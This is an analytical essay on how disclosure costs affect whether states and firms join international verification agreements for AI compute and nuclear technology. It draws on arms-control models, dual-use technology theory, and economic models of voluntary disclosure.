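# Disclosure costs and participation in international AI verification agreements

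## What verification agreements offer and what they ask members to reveal

The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated over civilian nuclear technology for more than a decade, and the talks repeatedly stalled. One reason was that Saudi Arabia refused to adopt the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about a country's nuclear work and wider access to it, including to places the government has not declared as nuclear facilities. Another reason, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an advocacy group, was that Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce both reactor fuel and material for a bomb.

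States and firms sometimes turn down agreements that would benefit them because membership would let outsiders learn their secrets. Designers of an agreement therefore need to know when this prospect keeps states and firms out, and what they can do about it. Governments have faced this problem in arms control for decades. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because proposals for international limits on the most powerful AI systems tend to rely on governments and companies allowing some kind of check on their computing.

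States sometimes refuse for reasons other than protecting secrets, though, and the Saudi case shows that their reasons can be hard to identify. Saudi leaders may have feared what inspectors would see. They may equally have held back from accepting the protocol to gain a bargaining chip, and if so the tactic worked, because the agreement the two governments signed in July 2026 does not require it. Or they may have wanted to keep the option of a weapon open. The crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would do the same as soon as it could. Better protection for secrets would ease only the fear of exposure.

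### Joining and complying

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification broadly, as any process that lets members of an agreement judge whether the others are complying. The inspected party is the state or firm whose conduct is in question, and the verifier is the state, agency or device that checks it. Some checking needs no help from the inspected party. For example, a government can count another's missile silos or power stations by satellite, a kind of monitoring that arms control treaties call national technical means. The rest is cooperative and requires the inspected party to submit information, admit inspectors or allow instruments to be installed. Satellites can observe a state whether or not it joins an agreement, so joining mostly puts at risk the secrets that only cooperation would expose.

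Deciding to join an agreement is separate from complying with it afterwards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons, does not require the Additional Protocol, so a state outside the protocol breaks no rule by refusing the extra inspections. For a state that has joined, the same refusal can be a breach. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors may never catch the underlying violation, because a guilty member can stop cooperating. The other members can then presume guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty text can make non-cooperation a violation in itself. This gives a cautious government a reason to stay out if it expects to refuse some inspection one day, because as a member it could be treated as a violator even if what it wanted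 to keep private was entirely legal.

### The exchange

The most tangible benefit a member can receive is technology, such as the reactors that Saudi Arabia wanted. Access to markets is almost as tangible. Baker and colleagues note that the United States controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If American suppliers could verify what buyers did with the chips, they could perhaps sell more of them while keeping them out of weapons programmes.

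Restraint by rivals is less tangible and, between great powers, probably worth more. Governments may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting only their own could leave them weaker. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. Verification lets each side make its restraint depend on the other's, so they can reach a deal that neither would risk on trust alone, even though the temptation to cheat remains. Their historical example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union could conclude only after new ways of verifying missiles made more deals realistic.

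A member also gains when other states believe its claims. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) gives the example of a state that could show that its civilian computing was serving civilian purposes. If it cannot, a neighbour may arm itself because it fears a military programme that does not exist.

In return, members disclose information, and some forms of disclosure reveal much more than others. A declaration is a written account of what a member has and does; under the Additional Protocol, it includes research and relevant imports. Military rivals similarly use data exchanges, in which treaty members regularly tell each other the number, type and location of the items the treaty limits. Inspectors check declarations on site. Under the Additional Protocol, they can arrive at short notice and visit sites that hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that build centrifuges (the spinning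 machines that enrich uranium). Negotiators can make inspections less intrusive through managed access, which sets agreed limits, such as allowing a piece of equipment to be covered, to protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

Continuous monitoring carries on between visits. For AI, Baker and colleagues discuss devices that would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that would measure quantities such as power use. A supplier may also have to disclose its customers' information, because know-your-customer (KYC) rules require it to establish who they are and, often, what the service is for.

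Almost all of these checks reveal more than they need to. An inspector who visits a centrifuge workshop to confirm that its output matches the declaration also sees how the workshop makes its rotors. Collateral information is whatever a check reveals beyond whether the member kept the rule. The disclosure cost of an agreement is what a state or firm expects to lose because others learn something through verification, and much of it comes from collateral information. An agreement meets the participation condition for that state or firm if joining leaves it at least as well off as staying out, even after counting the disclosure cost.

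### Who learns it

The loss from disclosure depends as much on who receives the information as on what the information is. Harack observes that states fear other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear that competitors will learn the insights behind their commercial lead. The floor plan and power supply of a large data centre are of much more interest to a foreign air force than to a planning office. Similarly, a rival company could use a company's training methods to improve its own product, whereas a regulator has no product to improve.

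A member may accept a very intrusive check by a body it trusts but refuse a light one by an enemy. It also has to consider where the information could go next, because inspectors from an international agency could remember what they saw and share it with their home countries. Harack contrasts them with computer code that both sides can read in full and that passes on only the agreed result. Technical methods for proving compliance while revealing less are based on this idea.

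Verifiers also need to keep some things secret. A test of whether an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon may contain dangerous information about such weapons. And a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its system to pass them, which would defeat the test's purpose.

### Four responses to a costly demand

A state or firm that finds the required disclosure excessive has several possible responses, the simplest of which is to refuse outright. Those that refuse are called holdouts, as are those that accept the basic form of verification but decline the fuller one. Saudi Arabia is a partial holdout. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the basic agreement under which the IAEA checks a non-nuclear-weapon state's declared nuclear material, but has not concluded an Additional Protocol (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

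States can also join on narrower terms. The US-Saudi agreement limits its extra checks to sites where the two countries cooperate. It is expected to enter into force in December 2026, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). India, as a state outside the NPT, did not have to accept all of the IAEA's model Additional Protocol, and critics call the version it has weak.

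Members can also obstruct verification after joining, through anything from delay to fraud. The Arms Control Association describes Saudi Arabia as slow to replace an outdated arrangement, meant for states with little or no nuclear material, despite repeated requests from the IAEA. Iraq and North Korea went much further, with secret weapons work that came to light in the early 1990s. These discoveries convinced governments that ordinary safeguards could miss undeclared activity, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. Deliberate delay is appealing largely because outsiders can't easily distinguish it from slow bureaucracy.

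Finally, a member can suspend its cooperation or leave. Iran implemented an Additional Protocol as part of its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, even though Iran was complying, and Iran suspended the protocol in 2021. The protocol's terms had not become more intrusive by then, so the likelier explanation is that the benefits had shrunk too far for Iran to consider the disclosures worthwhile.

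A membership list reflects refusals to join and departures, but not whether members have negotiated weaker checks or are quietly stalling them. Many signatories can be doing so even when nearly everyone has signed, so membership figures alone tend to understate disclosure costs.

### Four kinds of disclosure cost

Military exposure is the most serious kind. An adversary that learns where a member's military assets are, how many it has and how well they work can plan around them or attack them. Members that have done nothing wrong face this danger too, because even a legal air-defence site loses value once the other side knows its layout.

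Loss of trade secrets mainly harms firms, and states that regard their firms as strategic assets. The loss is unusually complete in AI because a trained model is a file, and anyone who copies it has the product, whereas a competitor who glimpses a reactor hall gets only some hints. Baker and colleagues therefore treat confidentiality in AI verification as protecting models, data and code from unauthorised access, above all theft.

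Some disclosures do damage at home, in court or in the press. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% on research to make its systems more capable and 4% on other research, which includes safety. Those two figures would not help a rival build anything, but a company that had told the public it put safety first might still not want to publish them.

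Legal and political embarrassment needs careful handling because a state's wish to avoid it can be hard to distinguish from a wish to hide violations. A state that is breaking the rules also expects to lose if others find out, but verification is meant to impose that loss, and an agreement's designers should not try to prevent it. Embarrassment deserves sympathy only when the fact revealed has nothing to do with the rules.

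Administrative burden is easy to underrate. Under the US-Saudi safeguards arrangement, for instance, Saudi Arabia must submit its declarations within 180 days and update them every year, along with a ten-year plan for its nuclear fuel activities. This burden fits the definition of disclosure cost only loosely, since the forms take staff time whether or not anyone learns anything from them. But a government or firm deciding whether to join will count that time together with the disclosure costs, and it weighs more on a small company than on a large one.

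Each kind has its own remedies. Covering equipment before an inspection may satisfy a defence ministry, but it doesn't help a firm that objects to the paperwork.

### Why AI proposals focus on computing power

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Developers produce it in a training run, a long computation that feeds text, images or other data into the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its output. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, which provide electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. The same kind of chip then runs the finished model for users. The computing power used to train and run models is usually called compute.

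Besides compute, AI development needs data and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns), which are easy to copy and hide. Harack and colleagues argue that verifiable controls are easier to place on chips because chips are physical objects. General-purpose computers are not a practical way around these controls, because specialised chips far outperform them. Controls on compute can also leave most people unaffected. Baker and colleagues, for example, limit their scheme to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months.

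The proposals vary in ambition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs, measured in computing operations, and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. Baker and colleagues set out what a verifier would have to confirm under a wide range of possible rules. It would check that a member's declarations about its uses of compute are accurate and that those uses comply with the rules. It would also check that the declarations are complete, with no unexplained activity at known data centres and no hidden data centres.

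Satellites can help find hidden sites, since data centres and their power supplies are large, but they reveal very little about what the chips inside are calculating. Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral monitoring is of limited use for verifying rules about computation, and that verifiers will need the inspected party's cooperation. This makes disclosure costs especially important for AI, because the same chips can serve hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies, and checking what they are doing may expose the secrets of everyone who uses them.

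Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Baker and colleagues concede that a verifier could prove a training run stayed under a set limit on operations without anyone knowing whether the limit was the right one. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same hardware, and if developers learn to spread training efficiently across many sites, inspectors will have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Harack and colleagues assume that both will happen and still think verification is feasible, though it would clearly require more inspection.

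As of early December 2026, no international agreement that verifies AI compute is in force. The nearest diplomatic steps are modest ones between the United States and China. In September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*) and a dialogue "to exchange views" on risks and benefits (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*). In November, their presidents reached an understanding about human involvement in military decisions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how it would work.

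Verification methods are also unfinished. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper from late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judge that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing. Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Harack and colleagues had earlier estimated that rules on what data centres compute, which were not verifiable when they wrote, would become so after about five years of serious effort.

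## When the cost of disclosure outweighs the benefit of joining

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an agreement that both sides want can still fail. Suppose a state could gain 30 by secretly breaking the rules and would lose 100 if the other members caught it. If verification catches a violation with probability t, cheating yields 30 − 100t on average. Cheating stops being profitable once t reaches 0.30, so the other members will insist on verification with at least a 30% chance of catching a violation.

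Better checks also reveal more. Suppose the disclosure cost is 80t², so it rises faster than the detection probability t, as it would if inspectors could do the crudest checks from outside the fence but had to enter the workshops to improve on them. If membership is worth 10 to the state before this cost, the participation condition holds when 80t² is at most 10, so t can be at most about 0.35. Any detection probability between 0.30 and 0.35 is therefore acceptable to everyone. At 0.30, the state loses 7.2 through disclosure and still has a net gain of 2.8.

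Now suppose the same checks leak twice as much, so that they cost the state 160t². The state will accept a detection probability of at most 0.25, but the others still need at least 0.30, so no agreement is possible even if the state has no plan to cheat. A compromise of 0.27 would reveal too much for the state and be too weak for the others.

One remedy is to design checks that leak less for the same chance of detection. The multiplier would have to fall from 160 to about 111, at which point a t of 0.30 costs the state 10, exactly what membership is worth. The other remedy is to make membership more valuable. At 0.30 the leakier checks cost 14.4, so the state will join if membership is worth at least that much. (The members could also raise the penalty for cheating from 100 to 120, which would lower the detection probability they need to 0.25. But a penalty deters only a state that expects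 the others to impose it.)

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Disclosure poses a further problem between military rivals, which *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyzes with a formal model. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, although rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that their weapons would produce and keep the money. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can make its compliance visible by letting the other side inspect. They try to explain why states so often refuse to allow this.

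In the model, two states bargain over repeated rounds about how to divide something they both want. One state, the inspected party, could build new weapons. Each round, the other state, the verifier, either makes an offer or stops bargaining and takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The inspected party chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still secretly invest in weapons at cost k, and the investment succeeds in that round with probability λ. The verifier detects the investment with probability τ.

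Under a closed deal, the verifier relies on its own intelligence, such as satellites and spies. Under an open deal, the inspected party also cooperates, for instance by admitting inspectors, and this raises τ. In both cases the inspected party has no reason to cheat secretly only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the inspected party would be with the new weapons than if the verifier had caught and punished it. The left-hand side is what the inspected party expects to lose by cheating. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both states the costs of arming and conflict, and the verifier can use it to reward compliance. The inspected party forfeits this reward if its weapons programme succeeds, since everyone then knows about it, or if the programme fails and the verifier detects it anyway. δ, a number below 1, makes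 the next round count for less than the present one.

Coe and Vaynman call the lowest τ that satisfies this condition the transparency requirement, which corresponds to the 0.30 in the numerical example. It is higher when a state could arm quickly or when the new weapons would greatly shift the balance of power. For instance, a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads would shift the balance of power less.

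The security requirement is the upper limit on monitoring, and it exists because the verifier may be tempted to exploit what it learns. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If they learn enough, the verifier may gain more by attacking, or by building weapons aimed at the weaknesses it has found, than by keeping the agreement. A promise not to do so isn't credible, because the verifier would gain by breaking it and can't unlearn what it found. The inspected party foresees this and refuses access.

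This affects whether a larger reward can secure a deal. In the numerical example, the state accepted inspections that leaked information once the reward was large enough. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the total value of peace is fixed, and a deal has to give each side at least as much as it could get by breaking it. The verifier could exploit what it has learned, and the inspected party could expel the monitors and arm openly. If those two alternatives are together worth more than the total value of peace, no division will satisfy both states. Offering the inspected party more only leaves the verifier with less to lose by breaking the deal.

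So concessions from the verifier cannot rescue such a deal. Extra value from outside the bargain, such as trade that would stop if the deal collapsed, might rescue it. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether the inspected party is complying. Both states would have to trust it to expose cheating and keep everything else secret.

If monitoring gave the verifier no military advantage, a deal would always exist in the model, because the inspected party could open up as far as the verifier needed without becoming less secure. This holds even if the inspected party could arm very fast and the verifier could respond only slowly. If monitoring were perfect and the inspected party broke the deal, the verifier would know at once and would respond no more slowly than it would have without an agreement. The deal would have left the verifier no worse off, and both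 states would have saved the cost of arming while it lasted. Mistrust and the fear of secret cheating therefore can't prevent an agreement in this model unless inspections also put the inspected party at risk.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that each state acts as a single decision-maker and knows the other's costs. Yet by Coe and Vaynman's own account, the United States largely failed to see how dangerous inspections were to Iraq's regime. The basic version also has only one state that can arm. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and monitor each other, and find that a severe enough security risk to either one rules out a deal.

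They also treat the expense of inspections as negligible next to the cost of arming or war. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a newer model of a pause in advanced AI development, makes that expense central. In the model, two countries can sustain the pause only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the sooner a country that secretly resumed development would reach the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival would have to respond.

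In Gan's illustrative scenario, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Deterring it takes more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security cost that Coe and Vaynman describe. If disclosure costs also rise with monitoring, the pause would become unsustainable sooner.

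### Which technologies leave room for a deal

How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is near the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick, small in scale and similar to ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit many military bases to rule it out. Inspections also threaten a country less if it has a free press and civilian firms run the relevant sites, because outsiders already know much of what the inspectors would see.

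Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, turn this into a general theory with two variables. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo vessel, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Distinguishability also depends on how the technology is produced and deployed, and on how quickly a state could convert civilian equipment to military use. When the uses are hard to tell apart, the verifier needs to monitor more closely, which raises the lower limit.

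The other variable, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector checking a widely used technology is likely to see other things that depend on it or are kept near it, so each check reveals more and the upper limit falls. Nuclear technology is highly consequential but has few uses, so an inspector at a power reactor learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

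| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, because monitoring can be light and reveals little. Example: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Modest prospects. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors can go. Example: warships |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology | A "dead zone", where adequate checks reveal too much. Example: cyber weapons |

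To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category over time, which made 29 cases. Sixteen cases involved technologies that were easy to distinguish but widely used, and in eight of those, states agreed on limits without any cooperative monitoring. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and states reached an agreement in only one, biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe count even this as support, because the Biological Weapons Convention has serious verification problems. Their reading is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to refute.

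Satellites are better evidence, since the same technology moved from one group to another. Early military satellites were few and distinctive, and the superpowers agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without any inspections. Satellites then gained many more uses, and civilian spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Relations between the superpowers also worsened at the end of the 1970s, which could explain the failure equally well. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the talks had stalled over verification before relations worsened, and that the two governments still signed a missile treaty in 1979.

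They also predict that attempts to control military AI will face insurmountable obstacles. Inspectors will be unable to tell military systems from civilian ones without studying their inner workings, and states will refuse to allow this because AI will be part of so many activities. They think governments may do better to regulate how states use AI than what AI they possess, although other states would then learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

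The forecast goes beyond its evidence, because neither AI chips nor most uses of AI resemble the cases Vaynman and Volpe tested. They left components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons out of their set of 24. They had a good reason, since states have seldom had much to gain from limiting such things, and including them would have biased the results in the theory's favor.

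Computing power is also easier to observe than software. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places it awkwardly between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster of AI chips is fairly easy to find, but an observer can't tell from outside what it is for.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because they see unusual potential in methods that could verify compliance with AI rules while keeping models and data confidential. Such methods would weaken the link between integration and disclosure cost, and the dead zone depends on that link. Daley regards it as conjecture that these methods would hold up against a hostile state.

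### The domestic-politics objection

Coe and Vaynman test their model on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers. They chose these settings for their variety, and they point out that these arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, but not how many negotiations failed because of disclosure or how common the problem was in the rivalries they left out. Vaynman and Volpe avoid picking cases by covering a whole population of technologies, but they themselves drew the boundaries between technologies and rated each one high or low.

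Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, argued that domestic political opposition had held back arms control as much as any other factor. President Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests but settled for a partial ban in 1963 because he couldn't persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, and doubted that the Senate would ratify a full ban without their support. President Nixon did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, partly because his defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed one. The chiefs seem simply to have wanted the missiles, in which case better protection for secrets would have made no difference.

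*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) gives two reasons why negotiators fail to agree on verification. The first, which is close to Coe and Vaynman's, is that the superpowers' adversarial forms of verification increased the pressure on each to gain an advantage by cheating or spying. The second is that people who don't want an agreement deliberately make the verification problem worse. *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher, 2019) describes how opponents defend their position with technical claims that nobody can disprove, when their real motives are political or parochial.

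The 1963 talks show how much room there is for this. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and, as Daley observes, neither came from a technical expert. In the numerical example, the lower limit of 0.30 came from arithmetic, but in practice a legislature may have to approve it. If the legislature insisted on 0.40, the inspected party's disclosure cost would be 12.8 even with the less leaky checks, which is more than the 10 that membership is worth. An opponent could therefore make the agreement not worth joining by pushing for the higher limit, without arguing against the agreement itself.

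Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is troublesome only because the conflict between transparency and security is usually severe. Each side refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks, so those hawks remain unconvinced. They add that even people who want military superiority should prefer to have it as cheaply as possible.

This argument is persuasive for hawks who sincerely fear cheating, but much weaker for people who would lose from the agreement itself. A general whose missile programme it would cancel, for example, would bear that loss while the savings went to the country. A model that treats each state as a single decision-maker leaves out such people.

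Coe and Vaynman's own history also gives domestic politics a larger role than their reply does. They report that Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s after concluding that their military was resisting mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The disclosure cost was real, but it fell on the military rather than on the country's security. Vaynman has since accepted part of the objection, warning with Egel in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that domestic pressure for more transparency than an agreement needs can undermine the agreement. Disclosure costs have probably prevented some agreements, but Coe and Vaynman have not shown that these costs are the main obstacle to arms control.

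The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Daley expects this in AI, where governments that fear spying would restrict access, leaving doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents could use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which would revive the fear of spying. Better analytical tools might not break the cycle, because a verifier that could detect more from the same data could also infer more about a laboratory's research schedule or a country's reserves of computing power. It could also reanalyze stored data years later with stronger tools.

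The remedies differ, though: a less revealing check helps a state that fears exposure, while a government that faces opposition at home may have to win over its opponents with concessions. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of the domestic side of American arms control, finds that dovish leaders partly offset cuts in the weapons a treaty covers with increases in weapons it doesn't. New verification technology offers a rough way to tell the two problems apart. If a state was refusing because it feared exposure, a less revealing check should make it more willing to join, but opponents who never wanted the agreement will look for another objection.

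## What others infer from a refusal to disclose

Outsiders who see a government refuse inspections have to guess why. In *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised*, Carlson (2026) criticises the US-Saudi nuclear agreement for not requiring the Additional Protocol, which he argues no country has a legitimate reason to refuse. He thinks a demand for more limited safeguards suggests that a government intends to keep its nuclear options open. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the early 1980s, mostly between sellers and buyers, and their models show what must be true for it to be sound.

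### Why everyone might disclose

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague or leave the label blank but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards at no cost. Suppose the label promises at least six apples. A buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have got a better price by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, a blank label means an empty box. Vagueness therefore gains the seller nothing, and Grossman concludes that even a monopolist will reveal a product's exact quality without being legally required to.

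Economists call this process unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, others will assume that the rest average 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by disclosing. The remaining silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose too. This continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by disclosing.

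Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* reaches the same result with a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman discloses everything that matters. Milgrom admits that this takes verification to an extreme, because the buyer must be able to check even the claim "I have reported everything I know". In arms control, that claim is the hardest to check, because it is much harder for inspectors to confirm that no undeclared plant exists than to confirm that a declared plant is what the government says it is.

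If checks cost nothing and showed conclusively whether a state was complying, every compliant state would accept them, so Carlson's inference would be correct. Neither condition holds in practice, and economists have worked out what happens when each one fails.

### When disclosure is costly

Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model in 1983. Suppose that each seller's quality x lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that proving it costs c. Buyers pay whatever quality they expect. A seller who proves x therefore ends up with x − c, while a silent seller receives the average quality of all the silent sellers. Smith gives the condition for the threshold quality T at which a seller doesn't mind either way:

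T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

The right-hand side is the average quality of sellers at or below T. If quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, that average is T/2, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c. Sellers with quality below 2c stay silent. That is 20% of sellers when the cost is 0.1, 60% when it is 0.3, and all of them when it is 0.5 or above.

Silence still lowers buyers' estimate of quality in this model, but much less than in Grossman's. When disclosure costs 0.3, silent sellers have an average quality of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for all sellers. A seller with a quality of 0.55 is better than average but stays silent, because it would keep only 0.25 after paying to prove its quality and earns 0.3 by staying silent.

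In the model, every seller pays the same amount to disclose, and Smith notes that critics often object to this assumption. Good news about a firm can attract competitors, in which case the firms with the best news lose the most by sharing it. In some versions of the model, firms disclose only moderate news, so those that stay silent include the best firms as well as the worst. An AI developer with an unusually good training method might likewise refuse a check to avoid attracting competitors, and an observer who took the refusal as a sign of bad news would be wrong.

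The evidence from companies supports the theory only in part. Smith cites research that found that firms often redact contracts in regulatory filings and that executives declined to give amounts, places and dates on calls with investors, apparently to protect commercial secrets. But managers also volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they delay. A government that expects to deal with the same partners for decades could have similar reasons to be open.

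### When there may be nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt their firm's future earnings. In the answer Smith presents, investors don't know whether the manager has any information. A manager who has none can't prove it, so one with bad news can stay silent and appear uninformed. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also found that this uncertainty leads to only partial disclosure.

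Suppose quality again ranges evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure is free, and a quarter of sellers don't know the quality of what they are selling. Smith's version of the model implies that informed sellers with quality below one-third will stay silent. They make up another quarter of all sellers and have an average quality of one-sixth. The uninformed sellers average one-half, so the silent group averages one-third, which is what a seller at the threshold could get by disclosing. Buyers therefore pay uninformed sellers one-third for goods worth one-half on average.

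The same logic applies to anyone who has good news but can't credibly convey it, or who doesn't care what others in the market think. A government without the staff to compile nuclear declarations is in much the same position, and its absence from an agreement makes it harder to tell which other absent governments are hiding something. Practical help might persuade it to join, though better protection for secrets would not. Carlson wants countries that have the protocol to help those that don't, including some that have signed but not ratified it.

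### How much a refusal reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strongly a refusal should count against whoever makes it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 states or firms, 5% are violators who always refuse inspection, which makes 50 guilty refusers. If 20% of the 950 innocents also refuse because they fear disclosure, there are 190 innocent refusers. The probability that a refuser is a violator is then 50 in 240, or about 21%. This is about four times the original 5%, but a refuser is still probably innocent.

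Now suppose the check is less revealing, so only 2% of the innocents refuse. There are then 19 innocent refusers, and the probability that a refuser is a violator rises to 50 in 69, or about 72%. Refusal has become more incriminating because fewer innocents refuse, even though the violators behave as before.

Lower disclosure costs therefore make refusal more informative. In Verrecchia's example, cutting the cost from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce the rate of silence by the same factor, from 20% to 2%. This gives the designers of an agreement a reason to protect members' secrets even if they care only about catching cheats. Innocent parties that still stay out also attract more suspicion, so some will join, and unravelling starts again.

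However, the 19 innocents who still can't accept the check are worse off than before. If the others treated refusal as proof of guilt, more than a quarter of those they condemned would be innocent. Violators can also adapt by accepting inspection and trying to deceive the inspectors. If half of them did so, there would be only a 57% chance that a refuser was guilty, and the other 25 violators would be inside the agreement, where they would be caught only if the inspections were good enough.

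### Carlson's claim about motives

Carlson's best evidence is that 55 of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities have accepted the protocol, which suggests that most governments can tolerate the disclosure it requires. Ten have not accepted it. If 5% of the 65, or about three states, wanted to keep the option of a weapon and all refused, the other seven refusers would have some other motive. Disclosure is also a greater burden for some countries than for others. Brazil, for instance, has shielded the centrifuges in its enrichment plant from inspectors' view, and it has more to protect than a country with a single research reactor.

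The 5% may be too low for Carlson's argument, because he suspects holdouts of keeping their options open, which is a much broader charge than running a secret weapons programme. If 15% of governments wanted such an option and always refused, and 20% of the rest also refused, there would be about a 47% chance that a government that refused wanted the option. Much of the disagreement over holdouts is therefore about how common this ambition is among all governments, which can't be settled by counting signatures.

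A government might also refuse to disclose in order to bargain, as Saudi Arabia may have done. That would not show that it wants nuclear weapons. Carlson could reply that bargaining is not a legitimate reason either, and he may be right, but that is a judgement about what governments owe one another.

### When secrecy deters enemies

Unlike Grossman's seller, who wants buyers to think well of the apples, a state may want its enemies to suspect it of being armed. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small state that may have acquired advanced weapons and a big power that is deciding whether to attack it. Inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little, so unravelling might seem inevitable. The big power may be an opportunist that would attack an unarmed state but not an armed one. An armed state would then seem to have every reason to reveal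 its weapons, and the big power would infer that a silent state was unarmed.

But inspectors can verify only a state's weapons, not its intentions. If the small state reveals that it is armed, the big power may conclude that its leader would share weapons with terrorists, and attack. Armed states therefore have a motive to stay silent too, which protects unarmed states because silence doesn't identify them. Baliga and Sjöström find one equilibrium in which the small state always reveals its capabilities and another in which it never does. They cite Iraq, whose leader refused to dispel doubts about weapons he no longer had, and Israel, which has long kept its nuclear status ambiguous.

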